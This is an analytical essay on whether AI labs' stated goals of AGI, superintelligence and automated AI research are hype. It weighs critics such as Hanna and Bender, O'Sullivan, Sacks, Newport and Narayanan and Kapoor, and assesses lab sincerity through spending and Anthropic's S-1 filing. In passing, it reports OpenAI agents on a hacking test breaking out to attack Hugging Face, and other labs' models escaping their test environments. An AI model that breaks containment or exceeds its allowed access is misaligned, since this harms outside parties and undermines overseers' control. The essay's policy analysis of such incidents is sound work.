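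*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest academic version of the argument. In this position paper, 16 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups list six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "Illusion of Consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is the "Goal Lottery", in which people adopt a goal because of incentives or luck rather than its merits. The researchers give OpenAI's stress on economic value as an example, since many people would not choose that as the measure of what AI research is for. "Generality Debt" means relying on a tool's supposed flexibility to put off deciding what it should do and how to tell whether it works.

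Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the obvious answer, a better definition of AGI. A group led by Morris tried this in 2023 with a scheme of levels, similar to the official levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work avoids some of the traps and that they can't rule out its success. They still reject AGI as a goal, partly because they want the field to pursue many specific aims instead of one. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" carry so much cultural weight that people will project utopias and disasters onto AGI however carefully it is defined. In Tech Policy Press, one of them called AGI "a thought exercise rather than a practical research agenda".

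Later events have partly supported them. In early 2026 a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had already arrived. Salvaggio (2026) replied in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it had arrived only "if we squint". Seven months later Brockman left it to users to decide whether OpenAI's new model was AGI.

The critics themselves suggest two ways for policymakers to deal with the problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for highly specific goals, and OpenAI's two research targets are fairly specific, with dates and descriptions. OpenAI can still judge its own results too generously, but an outside examiner could at least try to check whether it has met the targets. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that privacy and fairness are contested ideas and that the disagreement can be useful, and legislatures have passed privacy laws without settling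 what privacy is.

The argument also undercuts the claim that AGI is a myth. If the term is too vague for anyone to confirm that AGI is coming, it is also too vague for anyone to show that it isn't. Its vagueness is a good reason to stop planning around the word "AGI", but not to ignore a plan to automate AI research by a specific date.

### What the talk crowds out

Hanna and Bender's most serious charge is that claims about AGI are "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". One of their examples is former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who has said that AGI will solve climate change, so people shouldn't worry about AI's own emissions. AI Now adds that anyone who expects AI to produce a flood of discoveries might conclude that science doesn't need public funding. In both cases, people would put off work they could do now because they expect a machine that does not yet exist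 to do it.

The *Journal of Cyber Policy* published *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* in December 2025. James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, gives this argument its most detailed human examples in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in late 2025. He describes warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at child abuse and violence all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it. O'Sullivan says these people are suffering now, while governments set up task forces on hypothetical systems.

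AI Now also worries about who gets to be an expert. The claim that AI will transform nursing makes the people who build AI sound like authorities on nursing, while nurses become people the change will happen to. AI Now cites a paper in *Nature* which reported that an automated laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists later said the work had overlooked systematic errors.

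O'Sullivan's legal evidence is more mixed than the rhetoric suggests. O'Sullivan says that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with civil rights, competition and labour but reserved its strongest requirements for the largest models. President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan concedes that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, but objects that it also devotes a section to risks from general-purpose models. In both examples, governments addressed present harms and future risks, though they gave future risks more attention than O'Sullivan would like. Researchers have begun to test experimentally whether warnings about future risks make people care less about present harms.

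Even if attention is scarce, the two agendas overlap. Some of O'Sullivan's alternatives, such as worker-controlled data trusts and Indigenous communities' control over their own data, are far from anything the frontier labs discuss. But O'Sullivan also suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before they release a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence could support both. O'Sullivan says none of these proposals depends on whether superintelligence arrives.

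The displacement argument is therefore about priorities. A labour ministry with ten inspectors has to divide them between auditing scheduling software today and studying what an automated researcher might do to employment in 2030. It could reasonably assign nine to the software. To assign all ten, it would need to believe that the 2030 problem was very unlikely or that one inspector could do nothing useful about it, and the existence of present harms doesn't establish either.

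### Deep hype

In an August 2025 paper, Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theory of how the companies' promises last so long without being fulfilled. "Deep hype" is built on promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Such promises are almost impossible to check in the present, so the excitement can continue for much longer than it does with ordinary hype. Ordinary hype gathers around a product or a breakthrough and makes investors afraid of missing out, but interest falls when the product disappoints.

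Uncertainty sustains the promise of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts the uncertainties around AGI into nine kinds. Four concern the technology itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each of these lets companies revise the promise when it is in trouble. They can change the date, the application or the definition of general intelligence, whereas a company that promises insulin either produces it or does not.

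In this account, "sociotechnical fictions" fill the gaps. These are imagined things that people in science and technology treat as established. They appear in blog posts, technical papers and testimony to legislatures, where audiences expect facts. Venture capitalists encourage founders to overpromise because they make their money from a few enormous successes among many failures. Their investment pays for data centres and researchers, which make the promises look more solid and attract more money.

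O'Sullivan describes the same loop. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the labs because the future seems to be there, and governments hold back on regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research get fewer resources. A forecast of AGI in five to 20 years is close enough to justify spending now and far enough away that nobody is held accountable for it. O'Sullivan notes that people have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI also helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in its 2025 funding bill.

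This is a persuasive description of how money and belief feed each other, but it has a serious problem as a reason to dismiss the goals, because a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true. If belief brings in hundreds of billions of dollars, and the money makes an automated researcher more likely, then a government that expects the money to keep coming should raise its estimate of the companies' chances. Belsunces Gonçalves avoids this conclusion by assuming that AGI is "not technically feasible", in a paper that analyses statements and does no technical work. O'Sullivan is more careful, and says that the important question is who decides what gets built.

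AI Now recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on ambitious AI, partly out of fear that Japan would get there first. The initiative failed to meet its own goals. AI Now reasonably treats this as a warning about public money, but it also shows that government backing cannot make a confident prediction come true if the technology doesn't work.

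The theory also has trouble with dated promises. Belsunces Gonçalves lists changing timelines to show that the horizon keeps moving, but the list includes Shane Legg's 2011 forecast of 2028, which has hardly changed in 15 years. (Legg now speaks of "minimal AGI", which may be an easier target.) OpenAI's research goals don't fit the definition of deep hype well either, since anyone can check in March 2028 whether the company has met them. The theory better fits promises like Demis Hassabis's prediction, quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, that people will travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy.

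O'Sullivan warns that private investors will keep the gains if the breakthroughs come, but that the public will be left with much of the cost of the data centres and the industrial policy that supported them if they don't. A finance ministry can refuse to take on that risk whatever it thinks of AGI. It could, for example, require a developer to pay for a new power line in advance, so that households would not pay for it if the data centre closed.

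### Selling the danger

Critics argue that even the companies' warnings that their technology could be catastrophic help promote it. AI Now says that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both present AI systems as immensely capable, "when in reality they're flawed". It thinks the warnings backfire by encouraging people to adopt AI and feeding the idea of an arms race with China. O'Sullivan adds that executives who warn of a terrible power present themselves as the only people responsible enough to hold it, a role that requires a great deal of capital and very little regulation.

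One of those executives, Sam Altman, has accused a competitor of the same thing. In April 2026, after Anthropic warned about what its Mythos model could do to computer security, he called the warning "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared it to telling customers that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. Altman is not a neutral judge of Anthropic. He also granted that some of the concern was real, which matters for the argument because a warning can be accurate even if it is also marketing.

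Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities gave outsiders something to check. On the San Francisco radio station KQED, the security expert Alex Stamos discussed a bug that Opus, an earlier and weaker Anthropic model, had found. The bug was in a part of the code that American and Chinese intelligence agencies would certainly have examined, and Stamos said they had all missed it. Nobody outside the agencies can be sure of this, because an agency that had found the bug might well have kept quiet. But the bug existed, and a model that anyone could use had found it. Stamos thought that if Mythos was as much better as Anthropic said, "we are definitely entering a totally new era".

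A warning about extinction is much harder to verify than a claim about software bugs, so it helps to look at what the speaker asks for. Altman caricatured the self-serving version as "We need control of AI, just us". A company that says this is using danger to ask for a privilege. If it instead asks for rules that bind itself as well as its rivals, it could lose sales, though it may hope that its rivals will lose more. And some of the starkest warnings come from people such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no AI model to sell and want the companies to stop. AI Now replies that such people help the industry whatever they intend. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether their warnings are right.

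### The same dismissal from the other side

Hanna and Bender, AI Now, and O'Sullivan want stronger public control over companies and the AI people already live with. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has also dismissed much of the talk about superintelligence, but he did so to prevent regulation.

In August 2025 Sacks posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". They had predicted, he said, that one model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his three reasons for thinking that this was not happening:

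- The leading models had similar scores on performance tests.
- Companies kept overtaking one another with new versions.
- Models were specialising in different things, such as coding or mathematics.

These were fair observations, and they counted against a rapid take-off that had already begun. They were much weaker evidence against one that might begin later, because in August 2025 no lab claimed to have automated its research. Sacks wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports. He also denied less than Hanna and Bender, who doubt that the companies can build anything like AGI. Sacks thought that AI was improving strongly and that America had to beat China at it, but he rejected the claim that it would lead to a runaway superintelligence.

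On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means rules that end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain, usually by imposing a fixed cost that smaller competitors struggle to bear. In an invented example, a reporting duty that costs $2 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $5 million. On this theory, Anthropic frightens legislators into imposing such duties, which then force start-ups to close.

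The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, whose post had provoked the attack, called it "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later Dario Amodei published a statement against "inaccurate claims" about the company. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes the wider quarrel, in which Hoffman, an investor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had put money into it. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to write laws for the whole country.

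Anthropic's record only partly fits the accusation. The company did back state regulation, and it opposed a federal proposal to block such laws for a decade. But the bill at the centre of the dispute, California's SB 53, required more transparency from the leading labs, so most of the cost would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals rather than small start-ups. Nolan also reports that Anthropic was the only major lab to support it. If the bill had been a good way for big labs to shut out small ones, the other big labs would have had the same reason to want it. Sacks has a better case about the combined effect of many state laws, since a small company selling nationwide might have to comply with dozens of them.

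Over the following months he extended the charge from one company to the whole movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he attributed the public's dislike of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he had warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race.

If a motive is enough to refute a claim, Sacks's claims are refuted too. He is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists generally do better when regulation is light. Hoffman's firm gains if Anthropic does, and Hanna and Bender have a book to sell. The rule would exclude almost everyone who has spoken on the subject, leaving an official with the 30% she started with.

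The two sets of critics also draw opposite conclusions from the suspicion that someone is exaggerating. Hanna and Bender think promises of AGI help companies escape state regulation, while Sacks thinks warnings about AI help bring it in. Both could be right, since enthusiasts and alarmists lobby different legislators. A minister who decides that the goals are hype therefore still doesn't know whether to regulate more or less. She would also have to judge the harms of present AI and the drawbacks of regulation.

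By August 2026 Sacks was arguing partly on that ground. He said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and have a reputation for long queues. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Legislators can examine how long a licence would take and what it would cost a small company without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

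## The case for watching the goals without adopting them

Some people think governments should watch what the labs are attempting without accepting the labs' predictions. One version of this view, which FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) reports among several that people hold, is that AI is a powerful but "normal" technology, neither pure hype nor on the path to superintelligence. People who reject both dismissal and deference still disagree about much else. Some expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as institutions can change. Cal Newport, a computer science professor and author, thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale and wants Congress to investigate the companies for chasing it.

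### Transformation at the speed of institutions

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It uses "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, whose effects on society are shaped by people and organisations over time. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to fit. Each step can only happen so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected the big economic and social effects of AI to take decades even if the models kept improving quickly.

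Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reported in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day. They also reported that the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. These figures are now old, and the first is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it looks. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI's software began choosing them automatically, so part of the obstacle was that users had to select them from a menu.

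The wider economy provided better evidence. The journalist Derek Thompson, who called the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI, noted that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. He then asked what would happen if the essay was wrong.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They say that many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down because they too assume that its capabilities will decide everything. Other people treat today's professions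 and rules as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. The "missing quadrant" is the people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

Their main example is medicine. To use invented numbers, suppose a new drug takes four years to find and six to test. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the drug arrives after 6.4 years instead of ten, and no further improvement in the search can bring that below six. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole industry. Kapoor and colleagues want to go further than the many people who stop at showing that the chief executives are too optimistic. They also want to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and which regulations would have to change. If reforms halved the testing time, the drug would arrive after 3.4 years.

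The central claim has survived since 2025, but their treatment of automated research has changed.

| Subject | Position in 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects | On the scale of electricity, over decades | Transformative, at a pace limited mainly by people and organisations |
| Recursive self-improvement | The field is nowhere close, and it would not lead to superintelligence | Worth measuring, to get early warning of AI's effects |
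| What governments must do | Keeping control of AI needs no drastic intervention | Adapting to AI needs "dramatic institutional change" |

The last row is less of a reversal than it appears, because the 2025 position was about restraining AI and the newer one is about reforming everything around it. The change on self-improvement is larger, because Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in 2025 and STABL now puts it first on its research agenda.

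Kapoor and colleagues still doubt the forecasts. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. Favaro and Clark similarly reported from inside Anthropic that Claude was much better at running experiments than at choosing them. But these findings cover only the models available at the time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as models improve.

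### Resilience

This view leads to a policy of resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They explain it most fully in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026 as a reply to Thompson. Thompson had accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers might require the government to keep some products off the market.

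Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen what attackers might target. They would counter hackers by paying experts to find and report flaws, and by using AI to probe the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids before criminals do. They would counter biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures are robust in this report's sense because they also work against attackers who don't use AI.

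They are suspicious of restrictions on AI companies, and give three signs that a measure is "extraordinary":

- It acts on harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

The more of these apply, the better the justification has to be. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also doubt that restrictions on AI would hold. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best.

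Even so, they accept that testing models before release could usefully give defenders more time, though not much. Suppose testing delays a release by six months and a hospital needs two years to replace its vulnerable computers. The hospital is then exposed for 18 months instead of two years. This supports their demand to start building resilience now, but it also supports the six-month delay.

Resilience also requires a lot from governments. Legislatures have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to get warnings to small hospitals quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing this well. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people with very different views of AI support. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that there are detailed roadmaps to superintelligence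 but little more than a gesture towards preparing society for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dislike the finance ministry economist multiplying probabilities. They argue that estimates of AI risk lack the kind of evidence insurers use to set prices, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club reading group. They want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty. That is sensible, but a minister still has to set a budget this year, and that budget will imply a probability even if the minister refuses to name one.

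Their case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes and environmental damage, as a reviewer points out in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship. A legislature could therefore adopt the whole resilience programme and also pass a deepfake law.

### Harm from chasing an impossible goal

Newport used to sound more like the people who call the goals marketing. In a June 2026 newspaper article, quoted in the blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), he described Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* as "a classic of the form: a scary-sounding report". In September, an Anthropic engineer resigned in protest at the race to superintelligence, and colleagues publicly agreed with much of the engineer's warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing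 everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Newport (2026) believed they meant what they said and was appalled by it in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

He did not think they were right. A day later Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, made an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence. Nobody knows how to, and larger language models will not be enough.
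2. Many people at the two companies nevertheless believe that humanity's fate depends on winning the race to build it.
3. People who believe that care less about the damage they do on the way.
4. The damage is avoidable, and the companies will not reform themselves, so the government should intervene.

Newport's main evidence is that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

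The argument is easier to judge with the two sources of harm written separately. If *q* is the chance that the companies succeed, *S* the harm that success would do, and *R* the harm they do by trying, the expected harm is

*q* × *S* + *R*.

People who dismiss the goal set *q* at zero and often forget about *R*. Newport also sets *q* at zero, but he thinks *R* alone is enough to justify regulation. His case therefore barely depends on *q* being zero, and someone who puts it at 20% can accept the rest of his argument. Disbelief does affect the remedy, though. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", so he wants the labs to follow ordinary research safety rules and make useful products. Yudkowsky and Soares think *S* is everyone's death, so they want the labs to stop.

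Newport's account of motives is weaker. He grants that OpenAI's interest in going public may have added to the pressure to do well on the hacking test, though he thinks ideology mattered more. A reader commented on the essay that models from Meta and the Chinese Kimi series had also escaped their test environments, which is hard to explain if the cause is beliefs peculiar to OpenAI and Anthropic. Newport did not reply. Competition would explain all these cases at least as well, and a rule that keeps hacking tests off the open internet would work whichever explanation is correct.

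The difference matters more for the inquiry that Newport (2026), in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, wants Congress to hold. It would cover the experiments that cause trouble, the labs' safety procedures, and the influence of "apocalyptic futurist ideologies" on their decisions. He wants to know, for instance, why OpenAI did not stop its tests after the first unauthorised attack, and why nobody is pursuing criminal liability. Answers to questions like these could lead directly to rules, such as a requirement that companies isolate their experiments. It is harder to see what law would follow from investigating the ideologies, since Congress can't tell a company's engineers what to believe about the future.

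Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, also doubts superintelligence but supports regulation, in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argues that self-improvement must level off, just as a web browser can fetch a page faster and faster but never before the user asks for it. The analogy shows that there is a ceiling, but gives no reason to think it is near human ability. He thinks the program in the Hugging Face break-in was doing what people had told it to do, and so he wants to regulate the people. He wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. Kapoor and Narayanan distrust precautionary restrictions such as approval before release, so Kaplan wants a stricter rule than they do on this point, even though he thinks superintelligence is a fantasy.

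### If the labs outrun everyone else

People who want governments to prepare for the companies' success reply that gradual adaptation works only if the dangers are gradual too. In February 2026 Hyperdimensional predicted that within a year or two each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. According to AEI's *The Coming Acceleration*, self-improving AI could spread through society in years, whereas steam engines and electricity took decades. The blogger oliviahelens thinks, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that the essay on normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The blogger grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

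Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that many of the limits on AI come from outside the technology. A model that redesigned itself overnight would still need patients for a drug trial and a regulator's permission to sell the drug. This answer is good for benefits but, as they accept, much weaker for attacks, because a criminal can break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to reorganise.

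They give no plan for the case in which they are wrong about speed. The 2025 essay rejects a "fast takeoff" and says that it is therefore not useful to look beyond the world it describes. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario of imminent superintelligence, pressed them on recursive self-improvement. In the guide, they briefly restated their view and declined to answer him point by point because they expected the two sides to talk past each other. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. They also thought that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong.

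Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved some way towards the other side on policy. A joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), supports independent audits, more transparency from developers and measures to prevent unmonitored self-improvement. The Hugging Face break-in suggests why they needed to move. They had written in 2025 that risks arise when companies deploy AI, rather than when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. If any test with a route to the internet counts as a deployment, some risky deployments happen inside the labs, and a hospital can't prepare for them without information that only the labs have.

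Newport answers the objection by denying that the labs are getting close. He calls the idea that models will design their own successors a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, but old predictions can still come true. The reader who brought up Meta and Kimi also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that does not use language. The best models scored at most 2% on it early in 2026 and had solved it completely by September. Newport did not reply to that either. Solving one test does not mean superintelligence is close. But Newport says that "many, many key technical innovations" are still missing and doesn't name any, so his readers can't tell what progress would change his mind.

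### Who chooses the questions

Critics who see the companies' goals as marketing worry instead that watching those goals still lets the companies decide what everyone talks about. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of regulating their companies. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, call it "a scandal" that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate.

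Both complaints could also apply to STABL and to Newport's inquiry, though neither was aimed at them. STABL's first research question, how close AI is to improving itself, comes directly from the labs' ambitions. A congressional hearing on OpenAI's ideology would put Altman on television to talk about superintelligence.

Newport shares the complaint, but he thinks the inquiry would help. He wants to stop a few private companies from dictating how people should feel about AI. In a hearing, Congress would ask the questions, and it could make the companies justify particular experiments instead of talking about "AI" as one unstoppable thing. He does not consider that the hearing might also give them publicity. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the 2025 essay partly because they thought the superintelligence view already dominated discussion, and they have since argued that people should spend less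 effort on predicting AI's future and more on measuring its present. Independent measurement does take some power away from the companies, because a lab finds it harder to advertise AI agents as scientists when outside reviewers reject the agents' papers. But measuring self-improvement also takes researchers' time away from problems like the warehouse software that worries O'Sullivan.

The political scientist David Karpf agrees with Newport about the labs' staff but is much more pessimistic about the remedy. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), he says that the staff sincerely believe their warnings but nobody else should, and that the warnings produce another round of marketing anyway. He would normally favour strong regulation, but he thinks that the Trump administration will never govern AI sensibly and that Washington will need a long time to rebuild its expertise,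 so he wants to slow the industry from outside by fighting new data centres. Kapoor and Narayanan think reformers should instead repair the ordinary institutions of government, since the next dangerous technology will need them too.

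## Do the companies mean what they say?

Newport and Karpf both think that people at the labs sincerely believe in superintelligence, while Hanna and Bender treat talk of AGI largely as a way to raise money. The two sides disagree about the first of the four claims in a stated ambition, that the company intends to do what it has announced. To assess that claim, an official can ask whether Dario Amodei has acted more as he would if he believed his own statements or more as he would if he didn't.

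Anyone testing a company's sincerity has to decide which statement to test. Anthropic has told the public that it is automating its research, that this is dangerous, and that it would slow down if its rivals did. It could be sincere about automating its research and much less sincere about its willingness to slow down.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. A costly signal is an act or statement that would carry a large loss or risk for someone who did not believe what it conveys. For example, almost any engineer would call her own dam safe, but one with doubts would avoid moving her family into a house just below it.

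An act is good evidence of belief when a doubter would expect to lose much more by it than a believer would. Even a very expensive act can fail that test if there is some other reason to do it. If the engineer buys the house for a tenth of its value and rents it out, she may have bought it only because it was a bargain.

The official can use Bayes' rule again, as she did to judge whether a lab was on course. This time the ratio compares how likely the evidence is if the lab's leaders believe in their goal with how likely it is if they do not.

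To take an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab's leaders believe they can automate AI research within a few years. The lab then announces that this is its goal. She estimates that 95% of labs whose leaders believe it would make the announcement, and that 90% of the others would too, because it brings in money either way. The announcement is then only about 1.06 times as likely from a lab whose leaders believe it, so her estimate rises to just 51%.

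Next, the lab turns away paying customers to use the computing power for automated research. Perhaps 30% of believing labs would do that, but only 3% of the others. The ratio is 10, so her estimate rises to 91%.

If the lab had kept its customers, her estimate would have fallen only to about 43%, since most labs that mean what they say would have kept theirs too. She also learns very little from hearing the announcement again. Ten announcements would raise her estimate from 50% to 63% if each were independent evidence, but a lab willing to bluff once would probably repeat the bluff.

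### What the spending shows

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion by 2 November 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put the total in September at $518 billion, most of which the company could not cancel.

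Companies don't sign contracts like these for publicity, but they can sign them without believing in superintelligence. Spread evenly over the two decades that Rijo gives, $895 billion is about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, about 12 times what it had been a year earlier and equivalent to $68 billion a year. A manager could therefore sign the contracts expecting only that customers would keep wanting a lot of AI. This doesn't establish that Anthropic can afford them, since the payments will be uneven and it has many other expenses.

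Much of the money also belongs to other people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. An executive reveals less about his beliefs by risking investors' money than by risking his own.

Spending on automated research is stronger evidence that the companies mean what they say, although some of it would make sense for any software company. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's figure that its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. Even a bank would want its engineers to write code faster. But customers do not pay directly for an AI system that chooses and runs experiments on better AI, and if the system never gets good at it, the company has wasted the money. An official testing a lab's sincerity should therefore ask how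 much of its computing power goes to this work instead of to customers.

Anthropic gave METR, the independent evaluator, access to unpublished data. In November, METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. A lab that was only pretending to automate its research would risk a lot by showing an evaluator its records, so this is much better evidence of intent than the contracts are.

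The staff's expectations are weaker evidence, but they count against the version of the marketing theory in which executives tell investors a story that their engineers know to be false. In surveys from August 2026, which Anthropic published that October as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. If that version of the theory were true, the engineers should have been no more optimistic than the public.

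Answering a survey commits staff to little. People who expect great things of AI are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and staff who hold shares have a reason to be optimistic about its future. But these are mostly reasons to think the staff might be wrong, rather than lying. A Nobel-level discovery is also a much lower bar than superintelligence, and the survey covered only one lab.

### What Anthropic told investors

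Anthropic made one of its most careful statements about automated research in a document it could be sued over. On 10 November 2026, nine days before it sold shares to the public, it announced that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress set in its own safety policy. The announcement was in the second amendment to its S-1, the registration statement that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale.

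According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it makes two years' worth of progress in one, compared with the pace it would expect without much help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so hiring more people or buying more chips would not be enough. Anthropic must also think the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy applies whether the company observes the doubling or only expects it.

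Anthropic explained that the decision rested on how fast it was progressing overall and on what it thought later models would do, not on anything its existing models had shown. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns where the research is heading and the second concerns a single model.

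Zinner also traces how Anthropic's wording changed over 15 days. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, which it had met by 10 November.

A company can be made to pay for a false statement of this kind. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue over an important falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can be liable too, unless they show that they took reasonable care. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects many forecasts from private lawsuits, but Anthropic could not rely on it because it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public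 offering. Courts may still excuse a forecast that comes with specific enough warnings.

In a 2015 case about the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can be liable, however, if it did not really hold the opinion or left out facts about its basis that buyers needed. Anthropic could therefore be mistaken about its future models without breaking the law, but it would have run a legal risk by stating an expectation it did not hold.

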